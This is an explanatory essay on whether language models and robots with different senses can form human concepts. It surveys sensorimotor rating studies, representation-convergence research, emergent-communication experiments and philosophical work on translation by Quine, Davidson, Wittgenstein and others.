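In the preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 was the only model that matched people on any sense or type of movement, and the only senses on which it fell short were hearing and smell. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, both GPT models' ratings had a correlation above 0.90 with people's average ratings. For how much a concept involves the feet and legs, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

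Movement may be hardest because people seldom describe it. People rarely explain which muscles they use to sit down, just as they rarely mention that a crow is black. Xu and colleagues also considered that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does, and their data fit both explanations. More text of the same kind may not help much, since GPT-3's training text was already equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading, according to an estimate they cite.

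The models may also have learned more about the senses than they use when simply asked for a rating. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found that adding sensory cues such as "see" or "hear" to a prompt makes a text-only model's internal representations more like those of models trained on images or sound.

### Colour metaphors

People use colours to talk about things that have no colour, as in "feeling blue". A language model could memorise common phrases, so unfamiliar ones make a better test. Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical or embodied*, compared colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults, painters and GPT-3.5. Each group assigned colours to abstract words and invented ones, and interpreted familiar and new colour metaphors.

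Colour-seeing and colour-blind people made very similar associations between words and colours. GPT-3.5's associations were consistent from run to run but differed considerably from both groups'. It linked "math" with blue more strongly than people did. Stanford's business school reported that it overwhelmingly chose green for the made-up word "gricker". When asked to invert its associations or explain a new metaphor in context, it often failed to give a coherent account of them. The painters were the most likely to understand new metaphors by drawing on physical experience of colour.

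Stanford University (2025) presented the result as a sign that even limited experience of colour is key to its meaning. The comparison with colour-blind people is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because most of them see some colours and have the same culture and kind of body as everybody else. People with no sight would make a better comparison, and they reason well about what colours are for. The painters might also have done better because they spend more time talking and thinking about colour. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so current models may not share its failures with new metaphors.

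The method is still useful because a model that has only memorised which colours go with which words has no other knowledge to use when a researcher reverses those pairings.

### Why matching the average is weak evidence

Suppose a model ranks all 4,442 words by how much people experience them through smell. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings without ties is Spearman's correlation:

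ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of words and d is how many places apart a word stands in the two rankings. If the model puts one word 4,000 places too low and otherwise keeps people's order exactly, ρ falls from 1 to about 0.999. A model can therefore be completely wrong about something and still agree almost perfectly with people overall.

Averages hide the widow's case even more. Most people presumably don't experience coats mainly by smell, so a low smell rating for "coat" would be right. Her husband's coat is an exception, and we couldn't tell from any rating of the word whether a robot would recognise that.

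A model can also get better at matching human sensory ratings without gaining a new sense. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work in which training models on some of these ratings substantially improved their performance. The training may have reorganised information about the senses already in the models, but it can't have given them any experience of smell.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in two ways. In the rating test, the models scored 751 nouns on 14 features, among them colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models tended to do better.

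In the other test, the models listed whatever came to mind for an abstract noun, four items at a time. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the items into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations. For each word, they calculated each category's share of the responses. They then correlated the models' shares with people's across 293 words, separately for each category, and averaged the four correlations. The best model's average was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. In a second experiment with other words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did not reliably do better on this test.

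All the models produced too many verbal associations and too few items about feelings and inner states. As a hypothetical example, a model given the word "grief" might list "sorrow" and "mourning", where a person would mention not being able to sleep.

Translation probably doesn't explain the gap between the models and people. In the first experiment, people were given German words and the models English translations, but the gap was much the same in the second experiment, which used English data. Using an AI model to sort the responses also seems to have made little difference, since the average correlation rose by only 0.014 when the researchers re-sorted the output of three models by hand. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap either, because the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

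So these models can usually rate how much a concept has to do with emotion or touch when asked, but they don't bring such things up in the way that people do. The free lists are closer to the situation in the widow's home. She is unlikely to ask her robot to rate the coat for smell on a scale from 1 to 7, so the robot would have to consider smell without being asked.

### What images, touch and movement add

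If missing senses cause these gaps, training on images should help with visual concepts, and Xu and colleagues found some evidence that it does. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that correlate with vision in people's ratings. The strength of that correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, but only 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. In the preprint, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy things are to imagine. Touch also improved, perhaps because people can see many of the things they touch.

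But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI published few details. GPT-3.5 was also poor at visual ratings, so it had plenty of room to improve on them, but it had almost no room to improve at rating whether a word's meaning is good or bad. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 gave more human-like sensory ratings than GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI had also trained on sound.

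A fairer comparison tests one language model with and without training on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four such pairs in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, as part of a test of 30 models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, or which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. The versions trained on images scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. The best of the 30 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, compared with 86% for people.

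Nearly all the models did worst on the visual questions. One small text-only model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 38% on these and 71% on questions about the other senses. This may have more to do with the questions than with the senses, because people often write that coffee is bitter but rarely describe what happens to a particular shape when it turns.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its score is little guide to what models can do now. The finding about images has held up better. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compared text-only models with versions trained on images, using a problem that is much easier to solve as a picture than in words. When the problem was given as text, training on images brought essentially no benefit in either of two model families. The models could read a picture if they were given one, but didn't form anything like a picture from a description. Training aimed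 directly at how the model represents text did improve the results, so the problem may be the usual training method.

Comparisons between models and brain activity are also inconclusive. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) cites a study of concept words that favours models trained on images and a study of information about experience that favours text-only models.

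Touch and movement ought to matter more for a robot, since the models in Xu and colleagues' study were weakest on movement. But data from these senses may be only loosely connected to words. *The Semantic Lifecycle in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes UniTouch, a system that links touch readings to language through images. The system can name things by touch, but what it connects with "rough" may depend heavily on how rough things look.

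*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar weakness in vision-language-action models. Developers usually train these models to reproduce movements accurately in physical space, and assume that a movement with a small error will still match the instruction, but it might not. For example, people have different words for putting a cup down and dropping it from just above the table, and care a great deal about the difference, even though the two movements follow nearly the same path.

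Adding images seems to improve models' ratings of visual concepts and some related ones, such as touch, but it adds little in the controlled comparisons. There is less evidence about touch and movement data, and none of these results shows that adding a modality makes a model match people.

### Words without senses, and senses without words

The widow's robot has the word "smell" but no nose, and its heat camera registers patterns that people have no words for, such as a handprint shrinking and fading on a cup.

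A language model learns about smell from what people have written. A robot using one could probably explain that clothes hold a person's scent and that washing removes it. Suppose the widow asks the robot to wash the coats in the hall. If it behaves like the models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested, it might answer correctly when asked what washing does to a scent, but still wash her husband's coat because nobody had asked about the scent. This is a guess, since their experiments were about abstract words. A gas sensor would let the robot detect the coat's smell, but wouldn't by itself make the robot consider that washing would remove it before starting the machine.

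With heat, the robot has readings and needs words for them. *Beyond Omni* (2026) describes a model for robot senses whose developers write a caption for each reading, putting its physical information into words. They train the model to produce the right caption from the reading, and also to give each reading a representation close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. A common formula for this second kind of training is

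Lᵢ = −log [ exp(s(xᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) ]

where xᵢ is a reading, cᵢ is its caption, s measures how similar their vectors are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. Training tries to make L small by bringing the fraction close to 1.

Suppose two handprints, one fading quickly and one slowly, both have the caption "a warm patch on a cup". The sum then contains two identical terms, so the fraction can never exceed one half, however the model represents the handprints. Neither this part of the training nor learning to produce the caption rewards the model for telling them apart. The model might still represent the difference by accident, or because the robot needs it for some other task. A caption could also include numbers, such as the temperature and the rate of cooling, but somebody would first have to realise that the rate of cooling was worth recording.

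The robot's success at ordinary tasks wouldn't show whether it had connected its words and sensor readings properly. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) points out that success in robot tests can depend on grip, object recognition and language together, so it keeps the movement the same and varies only the meaning of the instruction. In the widow's hall, a tester could hang two coats on identical hooks, tell the robot that one is muddy and the other still smells of her husband, and ask it to wash the one that would lose nothing by being washed.

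## Would minds with different senses form the same concepts?

The widow and her robot could use the same words but have different concepts. A mathematical theorem gives conditions under which one mind's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Researchers have also compared the concepts inside existing neural networks, and have let machines with different senses invent a common vocabulary. On the whole, a concept seems to carry over when both senses register the thing it is about; otherwise, the shared concept tends to be vaguer or missing.

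### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagined two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, for example two batches of rolls of the same loaded die. To explain what the batches have in common, each agent uses a latent variable, a quantity it infers rather than observes directly, such as the die's bias. Their latent variables may be very different even though their predictions are identical, a possibility that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

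A latent variable Λ *mediates* if it accounts for everything that connects the two observations. Once you know its value, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

It is *redundant* if you could work it out from either observation alone, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas very nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer at either end of the container gives the same reading, and if you already know the temperature, knowing exactly how the molecules at one end are moving doesn't help you predict how those at the other end are moving. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

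The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latent variables mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then be certain that her variable is recoverable from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Alice's variable is redundant, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable can be recovered from any latent variable Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ or X₂, because each of them mediates, so Alice's variable can be recovered from either one and is therefore redundant.

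For example, let S, A and B be independent flips of fair coins. Observation X₁ shows S and A, and observation X₂ shows S and B. S meets both conditions because either observation reveals it, and for someone who already knows S, X₁ adds only A, which is independent of X₂.

Now let Alice's latent variable be the pair (S, A). It mediates because S and A together make up all of X₁, so once they are known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. But it isn't redundant, because A can't be determined from X₂. If Bob's latent variable is (S, B), he can recover S but can only guess A, and he will be wrong half the time (H(A | S, B) = 1 bit). Alice and Bob nevertheless make identical predictions, giving each of the eight possible outcomes a probability of 1/8.

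Bob might keep track of all three flips, and then he could recover A. The theorem shows only that Alice has no guarantee of this.

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that tolerates small errors. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats both steps. The two batches usually give the same answer. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer from the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

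The result also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

### When the two agents have different senses

The coin example suggests what might happen between a person and a robot. Suppose, as an illustration rather than part of the proof, that the widow sees only X₁ and her robot only X₂. S could be whether a mug holds fresh tea, which she can tell from the steam and the robot from the heat. A is whether the mug is blue or green, and B is whether it has a fading handprint. Both could form a concept of fresh tea, but the robot would have no concept of the mug's colour, and the widow would have none of the handprint.

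The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that both agents agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ together, including how often steam goes with heat and how often a blue mug has a handprint on it. Neither the widow nor the robot can work these out from their own observations alone. They would have to compare their observations of the same mugs, which already takes some translation.

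However, a robot can have extra senses without violating the theorem's assumptions, because Wentworth and Lorell require agreement on only some observations. A robot with touch sensors and a heat camera could agree with the widow about what the two ends of a walking stick feel like, and the guarantee could hold for concepts based on touch. This fits the studies of blind people, who share touch and hearing with the sighted people they learn from.

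People's reports could also serve as shared observations. The robot can't smell the coat, but it can hear the widow describe the smell of the collar and her sister describe the smell of the sleeve. If the two reports nearly always agree, and only because of the smell, then the smell is close to a natural latent of the *reports*. Any variable that fully explains how the robot can predict one report from the other would have to contain the smell, whether or not the robot can detect it. What the smell means to the widow alone would be like the flip A, since her sister's report doesn't reveal it.

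This works less well when reports are unreliable. Suppose each sister says whether a jumper smells of the husband, each says yes half the time, and they agree on nine jumpers out of ten. No exact natural latent exists, because the only quantity that can be worked out from either answer alone is one that never changes, and that can't explain why they usually agree. The widow's answer could serve as an approximate latent, but her sister's answer would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly half that of a coin flip.

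The theorem fits even less well with "matters", the concept that caused the trouble with the coat. The widow shows that things matter to her by handling them and by talking about them. Either would be enough to show that the kettle matters to her. But her handling of the coat reveals nothing, so her concept isn't redundant over handling and talk, and the theorem gives no assurance that the robot has it.

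### Do neural networks end up with the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell gave two intuitive reasons for expecting different minds to settle on natural latents anyway. A system with limited capacity should keep only what it needs to predict one part of the world from another, and a system that has to cope with faulty inputs should track whatever several of them reveal. They cited a hypothesis about neural networks as evidence that convergence happens.

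Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even through different modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things, as pictures and text are, on this view, both shadows of the same world.

To test this, they took pictures with captions and gave the pictures to models that had learned only from images and the captions to models that had learned only from text. Both kinds of model turn each item into a vector, so one can ask which items a model places close together. The measure of agreement was

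m = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k

where n is the number of pairs, Vᵢ is the set of k pictures that the vision model places nearest to picture i, and Lᵢ is the set of k captions that the language model places nearest to caption i. If the two models always pick the same neighbours, m is 1.

When a language model was better at predicting text, the items it represented as similar more closely matched those that the vision models represented as similar. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues suggested that models that can do many tasks differ less because few ways of representing the world are good enough for all those tasks.

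But m reached only 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two of every ten nearest neighbours. That is still well above chance. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 if only one layer of each were compared. The paper leaves open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

Their mathematical argument for convergence starts from how often events occur close together:

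K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur near each other in time. K is high for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occurred together from ones that did not, and the best such network represents two observations as more similar the higher their K is. If every event has its own picture and its own description, and neither loses any information, K is the same for the pictures as for the descriptions. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions should then learn the same similarities between events.

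Colour seems to behave roughly in this way. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by which ones occur together in photographs, and compared this with how language models arrange colour words. The two arrangements were similar to each other and to how people perceive colours.

The condition that nothing is lost is strong, and it fails when senses differ. In the coin example, someone who sees only X₁ can't distinguish two events that differ only in B. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. They suggested that two models can align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. In the coin example, the inputs share one bit, the flip S. In their preliminary test, models agreed more when captions described the pictures in greater detail, as one would expect if missing information limited agreement.

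"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) also gives two reasons for caution. Robotics had not yet shown the same convergence in how models represent the world, because slow and expensive hardware limited the amount and variety of training data. And AI researchers often try to make systems that think like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Matching photographs with human captions is also a narrow test of differing senses, because people took the photographs, usually of things they found worth looking at, and then described what they saw.

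### Neighbours but not distances

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, larger models use longer vectors, and on some measures even unrelated sets of long vectors look similar when there are few examples to compare. Second, larger models have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers raises the reported score by chance.

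Their correction was to pair the pictures with the wrong captions, at random and many times over, and to calculate the similarity score each time. They included the search for the best layers, so that the shuffled scores benefited from the same luck. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled pairings exceed, the corrected score is

s′ = max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

A raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.20, for example, and anything at or below 0.25 becomes zero.

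Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the whole arrangement of items, including how far apart they are. The correction lowered the correlation between its scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues had used, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

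As models improve, their representations increasingly match in which things are neighbours, but there is little evidence that the distances match, even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. They regard it as a refinement of the original Platonic hypothesis, since representations that matched on every distance would also match on neighbours. They found the same pattern between language models and models trained on video, although only the larger video models showed a clear trend.

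Agreement about neighbours could be enough for much everyday tidying. The widow and the robot might both place the husband's coat next to her own coats and the scarves. But because of what she cares about, she also connects the coat to a pipe and an unfinished crossword, which are unlikely to be near it in a model of how things look or what people usually say about them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a system goes into the same internal state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state could stand for horses, or for horses and badly lit cows. Even if two systems agreed perfectly on when to go into the state, that wouldn't settle which it stands for. The paper suggests looking at what the system uses the state for. Agreement between machines also doesn't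 make a concept human. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate way of describing.

### Translating without a dictionary

If two models arrange things similarly enough, it should be possible to translate between them by matching the arrangements, without any examples of which items correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with models that turn passages of text into vectors, called embeddings. They used a million passages for each of two models, with no passage in both sets.

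Jha and colleagues' system, vec2vec, converts the vectors of both models into a common format and from there into the format of either model. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator is trained until the second network can't. A translator could pass this test and still mix up the meanings, so the researchers also required that a vector translated into the other format and back end up near where it started, and that translation preserve the similarities between vectors. When they dropped either requirement in one test, the translator almost never found the right match.

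They scored translations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. For one pair of models, GTE and GTR, two vectors for the same passage had an average similarity of 0.04 before translation and 0.75 after. In 91% of cases, the translated vector was closer to its correct counterpart than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. Across all pairs of text-only models in the main test, this figure ranged from 82% to 100%.

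The method did worse with less familiar texts and models. After learning from passages connected with Wikipedia, it found the right match for between 1% and 100% of medical records, depending on the models. The range was 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, though all the items translated were still passages of text. The method also needed many passages to learn from. It was right 81% of the time with 50,000 passages from one of the models, but only 1% of the time with 10,000.

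Jha and colleagues took their results as strong evidence for a version of the Platonic hypothesis restricted to models with the same modality and training objective. A heat camera and a human nose share neither. Matching concepts by their arrangement also can't distinguish left from right, because swapping the two leaves all the relations unchanged. But the robot and the widow could settle which is which by looking at the same scene together.

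### Machines that make up their own words

Roboticists and linguists have for decades studied how a vocabulary can arise by using language games, in which agents look at things together and name them. As *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) explains, each agent perceives a scene through its own sensors, the speaker turns what it perceives into an expression, and the hearer interprets it. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the agents learn. After a success, both strengthen the words they used. After a failure, they weaken those words, and the hearer finds out what the speaker meant. Over many games, the population converges on a common language.

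In 2005, Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme studied how simulated agents with the same colour sense form colour categories. Agents that learned categories on their own could tell colours apart well, but they drew the boundaries between categories in different places. When the agents also adjusted their categories based on how well they communicated, the categories became similar enough for them to communicate about colour. So even minds with identical senses may need to talk to each other to form the same concepts.

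Around 2010, Zsolt Kira had robots with different senses each form their own properties from their sensor readings. The robots then observed the same objects to learn which of one robot's properties tended to occur with which of the other's. This let them share what they had learned about an object in terms the other could use, and helped them identify the properties they did not have in common.

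In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) tested how much differing senses hinder communication between simulated agents. One agent heard a sound, such as a dog barking, and sent a message made of ones and zeros. The other had to pick the matching picture from several, and could send messages back before choosing. For comparison, they trained another pair in which both agents heard sounds. The table gives the best accuracy each pair reached.

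| Bits per message | One hears, one sees | Both hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

The agents with different senses managed to communicate about things they perceived differently, but they did much worse with five-bit messages and caught up almost completely only with longer ones. The pair in which both agents could hear did better with five bits than with ten, so a difference of a few points probably means little.

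The hearing agent's messages also retained traces of the sound's pitch, even when its partner could only see. Changing the parts of the message that varied from one sound to the next affected the seeing partner less than a hearing one. Pitzer and Mihai suggested that these parts may carry fine details of the sound, to which the seeing partner is less sensitive. If so, the two agents communicated successfully even though the message contained details that only the hearing agent could understand, as when Alice talks about (S, A) and Bob understands only S.

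Sharing a sense wasn't enough for agents to understand each other either. Pitzer and Mihai took a hearing agent that had learned to talk to a seeing partner and gave it a hearing partner from another pair. The new pair's accuracy was 9.2%, no better than guessing, but it rose to 53.3% after two rounds of further training and 75.4% after fifteen. Meanwhile, the first agent's accuracy with its original partner fell from 82.5% to 77.7%, and to 71.2% after 100 rounds.

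All these agents learned from being told whether they had succeeded. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, removed this help. Two simulated agents looked at slightly different versions of the same photograph, each through its own fixed vision system, and exchanged captions of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. At first the symbols meant nothing. When the speaker proposed a caption c*, the listener compared it with its own caption c and accepted it with probability

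r = min[ 1, P(z | c*) / P(z | c) ]

where z is what the listener sees. It therefore always accepted a caption that fitted its own view at least as well as the one it already had, and sometimes accepted a worse one. It then learned from whichever caption it had kept.

Ochiai and colleagues tested three pairs of vision systems. They measured how similar the systems in each pair were by correlating the distances each assigned between photographs. Then they tested whether one agent's captions helped the other choose correctly from ten candidates.

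| Vision systems | Similarity | Found the caption for a photograph | Found the photograph for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 92.3% | 75.5% |
| Moderately different | 0.42 | 87.6% | 62.0% |
| Very different | 0.07 | 59.0% | 35.5% |

Without communication, the moderately different pair scored 27.0% and 9.8%, so even the very different agents had developed a partly shared language. But they shared far fewer captions, and each caption covered a wider and more mixed set of photographs. The moderately different agents shared 39% fewer captions than the identical ones, though each caption was about as specific.

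In both mixed pairs, the captions in the shared language also reflected the first agent's way of seeing more than the second's. As a result, in the very different pair, the first agent matched the second's captions to photographs 70.3% of the time, but the second matched the first's only 47.7% of the time. If something similar happened between a person and a robot, the words they settled on might suit one of them much better than the other.

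These experiments are small. Ochiai and colleagues repeated each condition three times, and all their agents used some form of ordinary vision. Neither they nor Pitzer and Mihai tested heat, radar, or smell. Still, the falling scores fit the coin example, in which agents can be sure of sharing only what both can learn from their own observations.

Ochiai and colleagues also tried letting the moderately different agents accept every caption their partner proposed. The two agents' captions still seemed to agree well, with a correlation of 0.77 between the ways they grouped the photographs, compared with 0.87 under the normal rule. But they used only three or four different captions on average, instead of about 91, and found the right photograph for a caption 15.8% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The agents agreed because they had almost stopped distinguishing between photographs.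 The widow, who said nothing for weeks while her robot tidied, was also accepting everything it proposed.

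## Could a machine have concepts that no human language can translate?

Agents that share only some of their concepts can still translate part of what they mean. Philosophers have long argued whether a mind could have concepts that people could not translate at all. Their examples were unknown tribes, lions and Martians, and they had little evidence. Researchers can now look for unfamiliar concepts inside machines and try to teach them to people, and they have had some success with chess.

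### Too many translations

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist living among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" in various situations and noting when people agree. Quine called this radical translation, because the linguist has no dictionary or interpreter and must rely on behaviour alone.

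Suppose people say yes to "Gavagai?" whenever they can see a rabbit and at no other time. The word might still mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because every rabbit has parts and stages. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist could point to the ears and then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would suggest that the word means the whole animal only if he has translated "the same as" correctly. If that phrase really means "part of the same rabbit as", "yes" would be correct even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part.

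Quine concluded that several translation manuals could fit everything a language's speakers would ever say or do and still differ on what the speakers' words refer to. He thought no further fact made one manual the right one.

Most people would still guess that "gavagai" means "rabbit". Other humans tend to notice and name whole moving animals, as the linguist does, so the other translations seem perverse. The guess is less safe with a robot. A robot that senses heat might say "gavagai" at an empty patch of grass because the hollow where the rabbit had been sitting is still warm. Without a heat camera, the linguist would record this as the robot's mistake.

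### A language that nobody could translate

Quine's linguist has too many translations to choose from. Donald Davidson considered the opposite case in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), arguing that if we could never translate a creature's noises, we would have no good reason to call them a language.

His argument starts from a difficulty with interpreting anybody. We need to know what a speaker's words mean to tell what they believe, and vice versa. Suppose a ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats.) He may have misjudged where the masts are, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. You have assumed that his belief about the boat is true and used it to work out his meaning.

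Davidson argued that an interpreter can't begin to interpret a speaker without treating most of the speaker's beliefs as true, by the interpreter's own standards. He called this assumption the principle of charity. It means we can make sense of a disagreement with someone only when we agree with them about much else. Davidson therefore saw no clear way to establish that someone had radically different concepts rather than different opinions.

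He had another argument against languages that are completely untranslatable. Someone who believes in them has to say that their sentences could be true even though we could never translate them. But we explain truth in a foreign language with statements such as this:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence. Davidson thought that we cannot understand truth in a language without relying on such translations.

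Different senses alone wouldn't stop a charitable interpreter from understanding a robot. To interpret a robot that talks about heat, we need to know which of its surroundings are warm, and we can measure that with a thermometer. A robot would be harder to interpret if it grouped things in a way that none of our instruments was designed to measure.

Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world in which nobody develops beyond the mental age of nine. These people can talk and reason, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them suspected that there were truths beyond anything they could grasp, he would be right, even if another argued, as Davidson did, that the idea made no sense. Nagel thought that we might stand in the same relation to more capable beings, and that there could be truths beyond us even if no such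 beings existed.

This seems a good reply to the claim that nothing could lie beyond human concepts. It is a weaker defence of the idea of a completely untranslatable language. If the nine-year-olds met ordinary adults, they could translate most of what the adults said about food, weather and other people, so they would have reason to think the talk about relativity meant something too. A robot that speaks ordinary English about kettles and coats would give its owner the same kind of reason. Davidson's argument has little force against an untranslatable concept when the concepts around it can be translated.

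### The talking lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He didn't explain the remark, and readers disagree about what it means.

Many take Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion to be about the meaning of words. He held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, and a lion's activities are very different from ours. On this reading, we couldn't translate what the lion said. Davidson would presumably ask what reason we then have to say that the lion is talking.

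The text around Wittgenstein's remark about the lion suggests that we would fail to understand the lion's reasons, more than its concepts. Just before the remark, he describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions, where a visitor may master the language and still not feel at home with the people or see what they are up to. Perhaps the lion, too, speaks perfectly good German, and we follow every sentence without seeing why it would say such a thing.

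Dennett thought Wittgenstein was wrong. He wrote in *Consciousness Explained* that we could understand a talking lion with the usual effort of translation, but that the lion would tell us next to nothing about ordinary lions, because having a language would have made its mind so different from theirs.

Lions are also a fairly mild example, because they eat, sleep, get hurt and raise their young as we do. A home robot does none of these things but speaks fluent English. The second reading of Wittgenstein fits the robot better, since its owner could understand each of its sentences and still be completely wrong about what it is doing. Dennett's point may also apply, since what the robot says could be a poor guide to the parts of it that don't use language.

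### English words, other meanings

A machine that writes English might not mean what the English words mean. Cappelen and Dever (2021) raised this possibility in *Making AI Intelligible* with a story about Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the number represents how creditworthy she is. Lucie asks what *makes* it mean that. The bank can show her the calculations, but they are only arithmetic. It can also tell her that programmers trained the network to reproduce scores that human assessors had once given. With other training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's political views or favourite films.

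*Metasemantics* is the study of what gives words their meanings. Paul Grice, for example, explained meaning through what speakers intend. If a machine has no intentions, its outputs either mean nothing or get their meaning in some other way. In the second case, its words might not mean what the same words mean to us.

Experiments on simpler systems show that words can drift in this way. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Lee, Cho and Kiela of agents that had first learned to communicate in a human language. When the researchers then rewarded the agents only for succeeding at a task, the agents' messages moved away from ordinary usage but remained useful to them. Preventing this drift required extra constraints on grammar and meaning.

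A machine might also have meanings that no human word could express. Cappelen and Dever (2024) call this *alien content* in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They imagine a town where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media and traffic records, and identifies a crucial factor. It reports the factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undetected disease, but it might also fit none of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence".

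The system in this story at least sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, much as an English adjective does. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making AI that is free to improve its own methods. It might give up ordinary geometry, merge distances with times and political relations, and use symbols that each depend on all the others for their meaning. People might no longer recognise the result as a map.

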